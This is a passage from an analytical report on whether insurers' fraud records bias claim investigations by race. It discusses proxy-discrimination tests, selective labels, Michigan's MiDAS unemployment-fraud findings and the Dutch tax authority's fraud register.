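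Jung and colleagues also studied 2.2 million police stops in New York. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black ones and 58% of the Hispanic ones, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for the two minority groups. After the researchers controlled for everything officers had recorded before the frisk, the ratio fell to about 1.2. When they controlled only for the estimated probability that the person was carrying a weapon, the ratio was substantially higher than 1.2. Controlling for some of the recorded details had evidently hidden differences in treatment that the risk of a weapon did not justify.

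They checked their method on simulated data in which race had no direct influence on the decision to frisk. Among pedestrians equally likely to carry a weapon, the odds of being frisked were 1.6 times as high for Black people as for white people, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people as for white people. The regression with all the controls showed almost no difference, while their method recovered the true figures.

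An insurer would find this method harder to apply because a finding of fraud is often the insurer's own judgement, whereas a frisk either turns up a weapon or does not. The risk estimates also come only from people whom officers frisked, so selective labels are a problem here too. Jung and colleagues test how much unrecorded information could change their results.

Economists call a variable a "bad control" when an analyst holds it constant even though discrimination has affected it. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) imagine a nurse who writes up each patient's history and a doctor who then decides whether to recommend a cancer test. One economist gives doctors identical files for Black and white patients and finds a slight bias against white patients. Another gives the patients identical histories to tell the nurse and finds a slight bias against Black patients,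 because nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious terms. A third compares patients with the same underlying cancer status and finds a much larger bias against Black patients, who less often know whether their relatives had cancer.

All three results can be correct, because each economist has a different idea of which patients are alike. An auditor who compares claimants with the same fraud record is making the same kind of comparison as the economist who used identical files. Bohren and colleagues use "direct discrimination" for unequal treatment of people with the same file, and "systemic discrimination" for a gap that arises because discrimination elsewhere affected the file. Systemic discrimination is zero by definition if claimants count as alike when they have the same record, but if they count as alike when their past conduct was the same, the worked example contains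 no direct discrimination and an 18-point systemic gap among past offenders.

Telling claims handlers that the records are skewed may not be enough to correct for the skew. In one experiment, Bohren and colleagues asked hiring managers to rate résumés. Some résumés with typically Black names had the weaker work histories that earlier discrimination would have produced. Although the managers knew this, they rated those résumés about a fifth of a standard deviation below the résumés with typically white names. When the work histories followed the same pattern as the white applicants', the names made little difference.

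The managers may have had a good reason, since experience can make someone better at a job. Another experiment ruled out that explanation by assigning people to groups at random and adding a known bias to the scores their work received. Recommenders saw the scores and corrected for only part of the bias. Evaluators saw only the recommendations and made no significant correction, even though they knew about the bias and earned more for accurate judgements. A claims handler who reads another company's register entry is in much the same position as these evaluators. In the version published in 2025, Bohren and colleagues report a field experiment in which racial discrimination built up over several rounds of hiring. Employers discriminated more against inexperienced applicants, who then lacked the experience that later employers rewarded.

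A similar problem arises if an insurer compares only the claims it investigated. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, imagine police who stop white people only for serious violent crimes but stop Black people whatever they do. If officers then use force equally often against both groups, their records suggest equal treatment, although many of the Black people they stopped had done nothing to justify it. Likewise, equal refusal rates among investigated claims would not show that the insurer treated both groups fairly if it had needed much less evidence to investigate one of them. Under other assumptions about whom the police stop, the records can instead exaggerate some kinds of discrimination.

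### What consumer advocates asked for in 2022

In March 2022, two American consumer groups asked state insurance commissioners to look into this problem. They were responding to a New York Times article about State Farm, the country's largest property and casualty insurer. Flitter (2022) described allegations by Carla Campbell-Jackson, a Black woman who had worked at the company for 28 years, partly in its special investigations unit. She testified that managers wanted adjusters to "fill the cups", meaning to flag more claims for investigation so that the company could deny more of them. She said they also told investigators to focus on "inner city" neighbourhoods and circulated a list of areas with a supposedly high risk of fraud.

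She was testifying for Darryl Williams, a Black landlord in Chicago who was suing State Farm. He had claimed just over $400,000 after a pipe burst in his building and eventually received about $56,000. He said an adjuster had told him, "We have a lot of fraud in your area." State Farm disputed his account and denied discriminating. A former manager testified that the programme had only changed how the unit distributed claims that adjusters had already flagged. The federal employment commission sided with Campbell-Jackson, but its finding concerned her treatment as an employee and did not settle whether the company had treated customers unfairly.

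The Consumer Federation of America's letter *Combatting Racial Bias and Discrimination in Insurance Claims Handling and Anti-fraud Efforts* (2022), co-signed by the Center for Economic Justice, called for investigations of State Farm and a review of practices across the industry. It also warned that if insurers train fraud models on data from biased practices, they will create a feedback loop in which the models direct investigations to the same communities and "recursively emphasize" fraud there.

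A survey accompanied the letter. It asked each state insurance department how often in the last three years it had reviewed insurers' fraud and claims algorithms for racial bias, and whether it had:

- asked insurers to test for such bias;
- required outside vendors to submit their algorithms;
- collected data on claims outcomes that were detailed enough for a test;
- worked with community organisations to learn about the experiences of people of colour.

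The survey asked insurance departments that had not done these things whether they planned to. The Consumer Federation of America's *Insurance Departments Need to Investigate Racial Bias in Claims Handling* (2022) reports that the groups knew of no department that had vigorously investigated the issue.

The letter does not show that fraud records are biased, because Campbell-Jackson's allegations concern neighbourhoods and State Farm contested them. But if the allegations are true, they describe the unequal scrutiny that the worked example assumes. The data that the groups wanted regulators to collect could help show how common that scrutiny is.

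### Convictions and substitute variables

A defender of fraud records can answer that convictions are much harder to taint than suspicions. Criminal courts demand strong evidence, so relying on convictions should remove most of the false records, and with them the extra investigations of honest people in group B. But it does less about offenders nobody caught, because a prosecutor usually needs someone to have noticed the fraud. If one in ten of the correct records in the worked example led to a conviction, group A would have 20 convictions and group B would have 60, still a ratio of one to three.

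Research on policing supports this concern. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, treat arrests and convictions as imperfect substitutes for what people did. They cite a Seattle study in which concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Bohren and colleagues use criminal records to show how police discrimination can disadvantage job applicants even under a race-neutral hiring rule.

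Relying only on convictions would still narrow the gap between the groups. If the insurer investigated half of the people with a conviction and 5% of everyone else, it would investigate 5.9% of past offenders in group A and 7.7% in group B, a gap of 1.8 percentage points instead of 18. However, convictions are too rare to explain much of a gap between the groups' overall investigation rates.

Defenders can also argue that a model without fraud records might rely on worse proxies, such as postcodes. *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (Kamalaruban, 2024) offers some indirect support. In its tests on synthetic payment data, removing sensitive attributes such as gender did not reduce bias, probably because proxies for them remained. Removing a fraud record is different, but a model might similarly use proxies in its place.

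Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that removing a variable can improve predictions. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. If the area has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record. But a model trained on arrests will rate that person as more dangerous, because the police are more likely to arrest them again. Leaving out the neighbourhood would then make the model better at predicting crime, though worse at predicting arrests.

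A similar pattern appears in data about a medical programme for patients with complex needs. The model predicted future medical spending, which understates the needs of people with less access to care. A version without past spending and demographic variables identified more high-need patients and selected more Black patients at every programme size.

Neither result supports removing fraud records alone. In the policing example, the better model keeps past arrests and leaves out the neighbourhood, while an insurer that deleted fraud records but kept postcodes would be doing roughly the reverse. The risk of relying on worse proxies is therefore a reasonable objection to simply banning records as predictors. It is not a reason for an auditor to hold the record constant when comparing investigation rates, because an insurer can keep the record in its model and still have to justify the resulting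 gap.

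## The view that the record may be used only after testing for proxy effects

A middle position accepts fraud records only if they predict fraud for reasons other than group membership. People who have cheated once may be more likely to cheat again, which would be a good reason to use their records. But people with records may also be more likely to belong to a group in which insurers find more fraud. A model that leaves out the claimant's group would then give the record extra weight because it partly indicates which group the claimant belongs to. Supporters of this position want insurers to measure the extra weight and remove it if it is large.

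Many actuaries and insurance-law scholars take this view of the variables that insurers use to set premiums. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026), for example, builds on work by the economists Pope and Sydnor and the law professors Prince and Schwarcz. *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2026) cites a survey in which American regulators broadly agreed that insurers should test their models for proxies.

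### The proxy test step by step

The proxy test compares the weight on the record in two models of the same claims. The first model predicts fraud from the record and other facts about the claim, such as its size and the age of the policy. The second model adds the protected characteristic. In a simple model, the weight is a coefficient, which shows how much the predicted risk changes with the record when the other variables stay the same.

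According to the trade magazine Carrier Management, the consumer advocate Birny Birnbaum told actuaries that a variable that is a perfect proxy for race loses all its predictive value once race is added to the model. If the variable correlates with race but also predicts the outcome, he said, adding race gives a more accurate estimate of the variable's contribution. The analyst needs race only to fit the model, and the insurer does not use it to score new claims.

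In the earlier worked example, group B makes up 75% of the claimants with a record (600 of 800) but only 49% of those without one. Suppose that the true fraud rates are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| With a record | 10% | 12% |
| Without a record | 2% | 4% |

In this example, people with a record are 8 percentage points more likely to commit fraud than people without one in the same group. An analyst who ignores the groups will find fraud in 11.5% of claims from people with a record and 2.98% of the rest, a difference of 8.52 points. The extra 0.52 points arise because people with a record are more likely to belong to group B, where fraud is more common.

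Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Let R = 1 for a claimant with a record and G = 1 for a member of group B. The short model predicts fraud from R alone, and the long model uses both R and G. If b is the record's coefficient and c is the effect of belonging to group B, then

b(short) = b(long) + c × [P(G = 1 | R = 1) − P(G = 1 | R = 0)]

Here, the record's apparent effect is 0.08 + 0.02 × (0.75 − 0.49) = 0.0852. About 6% of this (0.0052) is a proxy effect.

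The formula is exact for ordinary linear regression. If the model contains other variables, the term in brackets becomes the difference in group shares that remains after accounting for them. Many fraud models use logistic regression, where adding a useful predictor can change the record's coefficient even if the predictor is unrelated to the record. Comparing predicted probabilities is safer for these models.

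A proxy effect requires both factors in the product to be nonzero. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026) state the same two conditions for premiums in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*: the permitted variable must carry information about the protected characteristic, and that characteristic must affect predicted costs. If the two groups commit fraud equally often at each level of the record, the record's coefficient will not change, no matter how unevenly records are distributed between the groups.

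Someone still has to decide how large a proxy effect is acceptable. Huang and Hooker flag a variable if the change in its coefficient is statistically significant and exceeds 10%, a threshold they describe as a matter of judgement. The record in the example would pass because its coefficient changes by only 6%, but it would fail if the group effect were above about 3.4 points instead of 2.

### Discrimination-free prediction

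An insurer can also remove the proxy effect from its predictions. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, begin with what happens when an insurer simply deletes the protected characteristic. Let μ(x, d) be the best prediction for someone with permitted features x in group d. Without d, the best prediction becomes

μ(x) = sum over d of μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

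This is an average of the predictions for each group, weighted by how likely someone with features x is to belong to that group. The insurer never asked for the person's group, but its prediction still depends on a guess about which group that is.

The discrimination-free version replaces P(d | x) with weights that are the same for everyone, usually each group's share of all customers. For a fraud score, the insurer would:

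1. fit the fraud model with the protected characteristic included;
2. calculate each new claim's probability of fraud twice, as if the claimant belonged to group A and as if they belonged to group B;
3. average the two results, using the same weights for every claimant.

In the worked example, the ordinary model gives people with a record a score of 11.5%, because it weights the 12% rate in group B by three quarters. With equal weights, the score is 11% for people with a record and 3% for everyone else, and the 8-point difference matches the true effect of the record. The insurer needs data on people's groups to fit the model, but it does not need to know a claimant's group to score a claim.

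This does not equalise the groups' scores. Group B's average is still higher (3.48% against 3.16%) because more of its members have a record. Lindholm and colleagues found the same pattern in a real car insurance portfolio with 41,608 claims, for which the insurer had recorded customers' ethnicity. Differences between ethnic groups accounted for 6.4% of the variation in predicted claims when the model left ethnicity out, and 5.3% after the discrimination-free correction.

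Proxy discrimination accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation, but it affected young drivers in one ethnic group most. Côté and colleagues found a similar concentration in data on 768,000 vehicles in Québec, with credit score as the protected characteristic. If the insurer just left out credit score, most customers would pay slightly less than under the discrimination-free method, but a minority could pay 15% to 30% too much. Abootalebi and colleagues found weak but detectable proxy effects for gender in two other insurance datasets. An average proxy effect of 6% in a fraud model could therefore include much larger effects for some claimants, so an insurer should check whose scores change most.

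### The credit-score study of 2007

Insurers have faced a similar dispute over credit-based insurance scores, which summarise a customer's late payments, debts and other credit history. American car insurers began using them in the 1990s to predict claims. Critics saw no persuasive reason why credit history should predict accidents, and argued that the scores raised premiums for minorities. In 2003, Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, to study the scores, including whether they were a proxy for race.

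The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) compares how much the scores changed each group's average predicted risk with and without controls for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income.

| | Without controls | With controls | Proxy effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | +10% | +8.9% | 1.1 points |
| Hispanics | +4.2% | +3.5% | 0.7 points |

Without the controls, the scores lowered average predicted risk by 1.6% for non-Hispanic white people and 4.9% for Asians. The proxy effect made up about a ninth of the increase in predicted risk for African Americans and a sixth of the increase for Hispanics. The scores also predicted claims within each minority group, so they were not only a proxy for race. Some other variables, such as how long someone had been a customer, had proxy effects of similar relative size.

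The FTC concluded that the scores had little effect as a proxy. It could not explain why the scores predicted claims, and it failed to build an alternative model that predicted well and narrowed the differences between groups.

One of the five commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented. According to insideARM, a news site for the debt-collection industry, the data came from five insurers with 27% of the market, and Harbour distrusted "the integrity of the underlying data set". In a 2007 statement from the Consumer Federation of America, Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center said the report "downplays its own findings about the racial impact of insurance scoring".

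Wu's objection would stand even if the data were perfect. After the FTC removed the proxy effect, the scores still raised African Americans' predicted risk by 8.9%. Passing the proxy test shows that a variable is more than a substitute for race, but does not establish that the remaining gap is fair. A fraud record could also pass and still account for most of a group's extra investigations. The FTC also had an easier outcome to measure, because insurers know what they have paid on every policy but not which of the paid claims were fraudulent.

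### Correlated variables and small groups

The proxy test works less well when the suspect variable and the protected characteristic are closely correlated. Bender, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) give two invented examples in *Practical Application of Bias Measurement and Mitigation Techniques in Insurance Pricing*, a Casualty Actuarial Society guide. In a textbook case, the suspect variable's coefficient falls from 1.40 to 0.02 when the analyst adds the protected characteristic to the model. But they think the coefficient is more likely to swing to something like −14, with an offsetting 15.4 for the protected group, if the two are very closely correlated. The data then contain too few people who have one trait without the other to show which trait matters.

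A fraud record is unlikely to correlate very closely with race, because most people in every group have no record. Postcodes are more likely to do so. If the fraud model already includes postcodes, they may capture much of the effect of race before the analyst adds race to the model. Adding race would then hardly change the record's coefficient, and the record could pass the test while the postcodes still acted as a proxy. An insurer therefore has to test its other variables too.

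Small groups cause a different problem, because the majority largely determines the record's coefficient. Suppose a record raises the risk of fraud by 8 points among 95% of claimants but has no effect among the other 5%, a minority group. If records are equally common in both groups, the coefficient is about 7.6 points with or without the protected characteristic in the model. The record passes the test, although it does not predict fraud in the minority. The analyst can detect this by estimating the record's effect separately for each group, much as the FTC did with credit scores.

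Bender and colleagues also describe matching as a way to isolate one variable. For each claimant in group B, the analyst looks for someone in group A whose claim is similar in every other relevant respect, and then compares the two groups' scores with and without the fraud record in the model. They warn against matching on the variable under test, because the results would then always show no bias.

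### Inferring race from names and addresses

Insurers often have no data on race, and in some places the law restricts collecting it. Analysts then estimate it, commonly with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to racial group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / sum over all groups r′ of [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

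Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that 3 in 10,000 of the country's Black people and 1 in 10,000 of its white people live in a certain neighbourhood. Someone with that surname who lives there has a probability of (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or about 67%, of being Black. A newer version of this method also uses first names.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, checked the newer version against the self-reported race of about 1.85 million North Carolina voters. They gave each voter the most probable label. Of the people labelled white, 86% had described themselves as white, but the method also labelled almost a third of Black voters as white.

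Errors of this kind mix the groups together. If white people pay less on average and some are mislabeled "Black", the average premium for that label falls and the gap appears smaller. Random errors would also weaken the proxy test. If the inferred group were wrong for a random 15% of people in the worked example, the estimated proxy share would be about 3% instead of 6%.

However, the errors in North Carolina were related to neighbourhood, because the method tends to assign people to the group that predominates where they live. Premiums also vary by neighbourhood. Xin and colleagues linked the voters to average car insurance premiums for their area, age and sex. Premiums were $2.66 a month higher for voters who reported being Black than for those who reported being white. Misclassification that only mixed the groups would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the gap by inferred race was $3.42.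 The gap by inferred race was still too large after the researchers controlled for age, sex, local income, poverty and unemployment.

The same could happen with fraud. If insurers investigate more claims in mostly Black areas, an analyst who infers race from addresses may attribute some of the effect of place to race. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such results as a diagnostic rather than a definitive measure of discrimination. They also suggest that a trusted third party could hold data on people's reported race and run the tests, so that insurers would never see the data.

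### A corrected test for 34 insurers

Even with good data, an analyst can misjudge whether a change in the coefficient is more than chance. Huang and Hooker show this with premiums that 34 car insurers in Illinois quoted for the same customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents, in 923 ZIP codes. To test whether a measure of the claims costs in each ZIP code partly stood in for its racial make-up, they compared the measure's coefficient before and after adding a variable for areas where at least half the residents were not white.

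The uncertainty in the difference between two coefficients depends on how they vary together:

Var(b(short) − b(long)) = Var(b(short)) + Var(b(long)) − 2 × Cov(b(short), b(long))

The two estimates come from the same prices, so they tend to rise and fall together. Standard practice treats them as independent and omits their covariance, which greatly overstates the uncertainty in the difference between them. Huang and Hooker's corrected standard errors were 92% smaller on average, and with them all 34 insurers showed a significant proxy effect, compared with none under the usual formula. At Farmers Automobile, the coefficient shifted by 22%, but the shift was not significant under the usual formula.

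The correction changed the significance of the shifts but not their size. Only 16 insurers exceeded the 10% threshold. The other 18 passed the proxy test but, as with credit scores, passing did not mean that the groups paid the same. Each of the 18 quoted at least $34 a year more in mostly minority ZIP codes than in white ones, after controls for claims costs and for being in Chicago.

According to UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*, Huang has stressed that the example illustrates the method and does not support conclusions about any individual insurer. The example uses neighbourhood averages and one type of customer, and the researchers could not see the insurers' own risk data.

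The statistical point applies to fraud models more easily than the findings about Illinois do. Fraud involves chance, unlike quoted premiums, which are always the same for the same customer. But two fraud models fitted to the same claims still produce related estimates, which an analyst should not treat as independent. One solution is to draw many random samples from the claims, fit both models to each sample and see how much the difference between their estimates varies.

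### What a pass means if the fraud data are biased

The proxy test requires knowing which claims were fraudulent. An insurer usually knows this only for the claims it investigated, a problem called selective labels, so passing the test may not show that the record is free of proxy effects.

Suppose that everyone cheats on 5% of claims, regardless of group or record. The insurer investigates 50% of claims from people with a record and 5% of the rest, catches every fraud it checks for and treats unchecked claims as honest. Its data will show fraud in 2.5% of claims from people with a record and 0.25% of the others. Claims from people with a record will therefore appear ten times as likely to be fraudulent, although the record has no predictive value. Adding the protected characteristic to the model won't change the record's coefficient, because the insurer investigates people with the same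 record status at the same rate in both groups, so the proxy share will be zero.

The insurer could avoid this error by investigating a random sample of claims. But even perfect knowledge of current fraud would not reveal that past checks had been unequal. In the earlier example of unequal scrutiny, each group had 1,000 past offenders, but insurers had caught 200 in group A and 600 in group B. Suppose 30% of past offenders and 2% of everyone else cheat on their next claim. The record's coefficient barely changes, from 26.3 points in the short model to 26.5 in the long one, so the record easily passes the test. Yet a past offender in group B is more than twice as likely to be investigated as one in group A.

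The test misses unequal detection of fraud because a record predicts fraud equally well for everyone who has one, even if offenders in some groups are more likely to have one. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that controlling for the protected characteristic targets proxy discrimination but may leave systemic discrimination in place. Côté and colleagues assume that there is no selection bias and that the insurer measures its permitted variables without error. They note that uneven enforcement of traffic laws could bias driving records and raise vulnerable groups' premiums. Fraud records could be biased in the same way, so an insurer would need evidence about how it and other companies chose which claims to check.

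### From premiums to investigations

Huang and Hooker test the prices that insurers quote, but a test of whether the record is a proxy in investigations has to use fraud itself as the outcome. An analyst who used the insurer's decisions as the outcome would only be checking conditional parity again. If the insurer treats everyone with the same record alike, group membership has no effect on its decisions once the record is in the model, so adding group membership cannot change the record's coefficient and the insurer will always pass.

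Corrections also affect investigations differently from premiums, because a small change in predicted cost changes a premium only slightly, but an investigation either happens or does not. In the worked example, the discrimination-free method lowers the score of people with a record from 11.5% to 11%. If the insurer investigates every claim above 10%, this does not change who is investigated. If its cut-off is 11.2%, the same correction spares all 800 people with a record from investigation. An insurer should therefore report how many investigations a correction would add or prevent in each group, as well as how far the scores moved.

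Fraud data are also much scarcer than data on premiums. The insurer in the worked example had 20,000 claims but investigated only 1,360. Even if it had chosen those claims at random within each level of the record, its estimate of the group effect would be 2 points, with a margin of error of more than 2 points. The proxy share could be anywhere from zero to about 12%, so the insurer could not tell whether it exceeded the 10% threshold.

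In Huang and Hooker's audit test for equal premiums, an insurer passes only if the data show that the premium gap is within a set tolerance. A third verdict, "insufficient information", does not count as a pass. If regulators applied the same rule to fraud records, small insurers would probably have to pool their data or run more random checks before they could rely on the record.

Insurers would also need to test each type of record separately. Convictions might predict fraud well in every group while unresolved suspicions don't predict it at all, yet both could pass a single test that combined them.

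## How accurate fraud records are and what they predict

A fraud record helps an insurer choose which claims to investigate only if the record is accurate and people with such records later commit fraud more often than others. Measuring accuracy requires rechecking old records, which happened at Michigan's unemployment agency and the Dutch tax authority after their fraud controls went wrong.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

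From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to look for benefit fraud. Under state law an overpayment alone was not fraud. The claimant had to have caused it by an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how the system got from an overpayment to a finding of intent:

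1. MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported for each quarter. If an employer did not break the wages down by week, the system spread them evenly over all 13 weeks.
2. If someone had both wages and benefits in a quarter, the system flagged the case and sent a questionnaire. It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, and why they believed they had been entitled to benefits.
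3. People had 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post. The system treated silence as intentional fraud.
4. It also found fraud if they chose certain reasons from a list, such as "I needed the money", even if they had denied giving false information on purpose.
5. It demanded the money back, with interest and a penalty of two to four times the amount. If they did not pay, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

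The first step alone could make an honest person look guilty. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the eight weeks they spent on benefits.

MiDAS searched six years back, so its letters often went to people who had stopped drawing benefits long before, and many learned of the fraud finding only after the deadline for an appeal. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, was told to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty because she had not answered the questionnaire. She said she had not known about it, although the court noted that someone had opened her online account 22 times before the finding. The contractor that recommended the automation had wanted to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud".

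The state later reviewed the findings that people had not appealed. The results appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | about 70% |

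Associated Press (2017) reported an error rate of 93%, but that figure covered only the 22,427 cases the state had reviewed by then. If the final total includes those cases, about 75% of the other computer-decided cases were reversed.

The two categories in the table overlap more than they seem to. In the litigation, the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of its findings might have been automatic, whereas the table implies 64%. The parties did not use the word "automatic" consistently. Staff who decided cases themselves could follow the same decision trees as the computer, which may be why so many findings failed even after referral to an investigator.

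A reversal did not always mean that the claimant was innocent, and some of the people cleared may well have cheated. The state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the original finding had relied on averaged wages. The federal government had since disallowed that practice, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often hard to get. Reviewers also overturned every finding that relied only on a missing reply.

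The 85% is therefore the share of findings that lacked adequate proof, and it is unknown what share of the people in those cases were honest. Missing proof is still a serious defect in a fraud record, because an entry implies that somebody has established fraud. The fact that a person never contested a finding is also weak evidence of fraud. None of the 62,784 cases in the table had been appealed, because the state separately counted the 4,955 that had gone through appeals.

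The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A state court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

### The Dutch register of fraud signals

Michigan's agency had at least made a finding in each case, but the Dutch tax authority's register, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), mixed findings with tips, suspicions and routine requests for information. The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined a copy of the register. Its report, *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), counts 542,284 entries on at least 244,273 people. The tax authority used the register from November 2013 to February 2020, but had copied in entries dating back to 2000.

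Most entries came from software rules that picked out suspicious tax returns. Some came from the police, other public bodies and anonymous tips. A municipality's request for a welfare recipient's financial details could also become an entry. About 1,500 entries were about victims of fraud.

Staff had ticked the "fraud" box in 47% of the entries for suspicious returns, and they ticked it by default when they imported returns in bulk. One employee said that about 80% of the returns they checked had needed a correction, but conceded that an incorrect return was not necessarily fraud. If an inquiry cleared someone, two of the three departments that made entries generally did not record the result, so the suspicion stayed on record. Another employee described tips of the "my neighbour has a big car" kind. Staff thought such tips were untrue nine times out of ten but registered them anyway.

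PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Particulieren* (2021), which the tax authority commissioned, examines 480 entries made by the authority's department for private taxpayers. From this sample, PwC estimated that, of the 114,978 people the department listed between 2014 and 2019, the authority had investigated the returns of 68% and corrected the returns of 51%. It also estimated that the department had ticked the "fraud" box for 34%, which in this department meant only that an inquiry was under way.

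Other departments read the entries differently. Some debt-collection staff took a related code, which 40% of these people had, as proof of fraud. About 5,000 people on the list asked for relief from tax debts after their entry, and the authority refused about 3,900 people with the code even though it had not found intent or gross negligence. PwC accepted that some refusals may have had other reasons but thought there were too many to be a coincidence. About 7,400 other people stayed under intensive supervision after the authority had accepted their returns.

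The entries seem to have mattered less within the department that made them. PwC found almost no references to the register in the reasons inspectors gave for correcting a return, and none in their reasons for a fine. Most of the serious effects arose when an entry reached staff elsewhere who did not know what it meant. Some front-desk staff could see only whether a person was on the register. People on the register usually did not know they were on it, so they could hardly ask to have their entries corrected.

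Evidence suggests that staff selected some groups more readily than others. According to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022), an internal investigation found that managers had told staff to use nationality and appearance as signs of fraud risk. The regulator's chairman said that people with Turkish, Moroccan or East European nationality had faced further investigation without good reason. PwC found dozens of examples of such reasoning in emails and notes, but could not examine how far it had affected individuals. The register mentioned nationality in only 0.3% of tax entries and 1% of benefit entries. None of these sources gives an error rate for any nationality.

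The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €3.7 million over the Tax Administration's fraud blacklist (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2022). The violations included incorrect data in the list and the lack of a legal basis for it, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*.

### What carries over to private insurers

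Neither case gives an error rate that can be applied to an insurer's register. Britain's Insurance Fraud Register requires proof of dishonesty on the balance of probabilities and notice to the customer, which the Dutch tax register did not. The tax register was closer to the files of unresolved suspicions that insurers keep separately. People with an open insurance claim also have a strong reason to answer questions, unlike people who stopped drawing benefits three years ago.

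But strict written rules do not ensure accurate records. Michigan law also required intent, and the state agency still made false fraud findings. Insurers, like that agency, have a financial stake in the cases they decide. Entries in a shared register also reach people who did not make them, which caused much of the harm in the Netherlands. The Michigan and Dutch cases do not show how accurate civil judgments or convictions are, because those involve an independent court.

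An insurer could measure the accuracy of its fraud records by drawing a random sample of entries of each grade and giving the files to reviewers who had no part in the original decisions. The reviewers should report "wrong" and "unproved" entries separately, since Michigan's figures combine the two. They should also report the results for each protected group, because the error rate in one group could be much higher than the average.

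### How errors weaken a prediction

Let a be the share of entries that are correct, r₁ the chance that a real past offender cheats on the next claim, and r₀ the chance that anyone else does. Then

P(fraud | record) = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

In an earlier example, the rates were 30% for past offenders and 2% for others. If every entry is correct, a person with a record has a 30% risk. If 44% of entries are wrong, the share Michigan reversed after a referral to an investigator, the risk falls to 17.7%. If 85% are wrong, it falls to 6.2%, and an insurer that investigates claims above a 10% risk would have no reason to investigate someone because of the record alone. These figures are pessimistic because they treat everyone whose finding Michigan reversed as honest.

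The 30% is invented, and neither case provides a real figure to replace it. Michigan's reviewers checked whether old findings were justified but did not examine people's later claims. In the Netherlands, the accounting firm KPMG noted that the department for private taxpayers had entered many people in the register to warn others about repeat offending, but had not used these entries to carry out its own policy on repeat offenders. The authority admitted in a 2019 internal memo that it could not establish how useful the reports were, because it hardly tracked what became of them. Yet it used a person's presence in the register as a risk indicator in three models for checking VAT returns.

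The defence's main factual claim is that people with a record of insurance fraud are more likely to commit it again. So far as that claim goes, neither case supports it, either for the population as a whole or for any protected group. An insurer that relies on it needs evidence from insurance.

### How to study repeat fraud

An analyst can test whether a fraud record predicts fraud by comparing how often claimants with and without a record later commit it. But if the analyst counts unchecked claims as honest, even a worthless record can look predictive, because insurers check people with a record more closely and so catch more of their fraud, as in the previous section.

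Looking only at investigated claims can cause the opposite error. Suppose 10% of claims from people with a record are fraudulent, compared with 2% of other claims. The insurer investigates every claim from people with a record and finds fraud in 10% of them. It investigates other claims only if they have several red flags, and finds fraud in 20% of those. Among investigated claims, people with a record now appear less likely to commit fraud than people without one. Pinquet and colleagues' approach, which models the decision to audit together with fraud, can correct for this if its assumptions hold.

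The analyst also has to count later frauds rather than later entries. PwC found that 5,608 people in the Dutch register had a new entry that resulted from intensive supervision, which an earlier entry had triggered. A study that counted entries would class them all as repeat offenders.

Finally, the study has to test each grade of record separately, as with the proxy test.

### Hit rates and their flaw

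A record that predicts fraud overall may still indicate different levels of risk in different groups. A common check compares the groups' hit rates, the share of investigations that find fraud. The reasoning is that if an insurer investigates group B on weaker evidence than group A, it should find fraud less often in B, so equal hit rates would suggest equal standards.

The flaw is that a hit rate is an average over all investigated claims, while the insurer's standard shows only in the weakest claims it investigates. Suppose the insurer investigates every claim with at least a 20% risk of fraud, whoever made it:

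| | Risk of the investigated claims | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | half at 20%, half at 60% | 40% |
| Group B | all at 25% | 25% |

The insurer has used the same threshold for everyone. The hit rate is lower in group B because group A has more claims that are very likely to be fraudulent, though the difference could be mistaken for discrimination.

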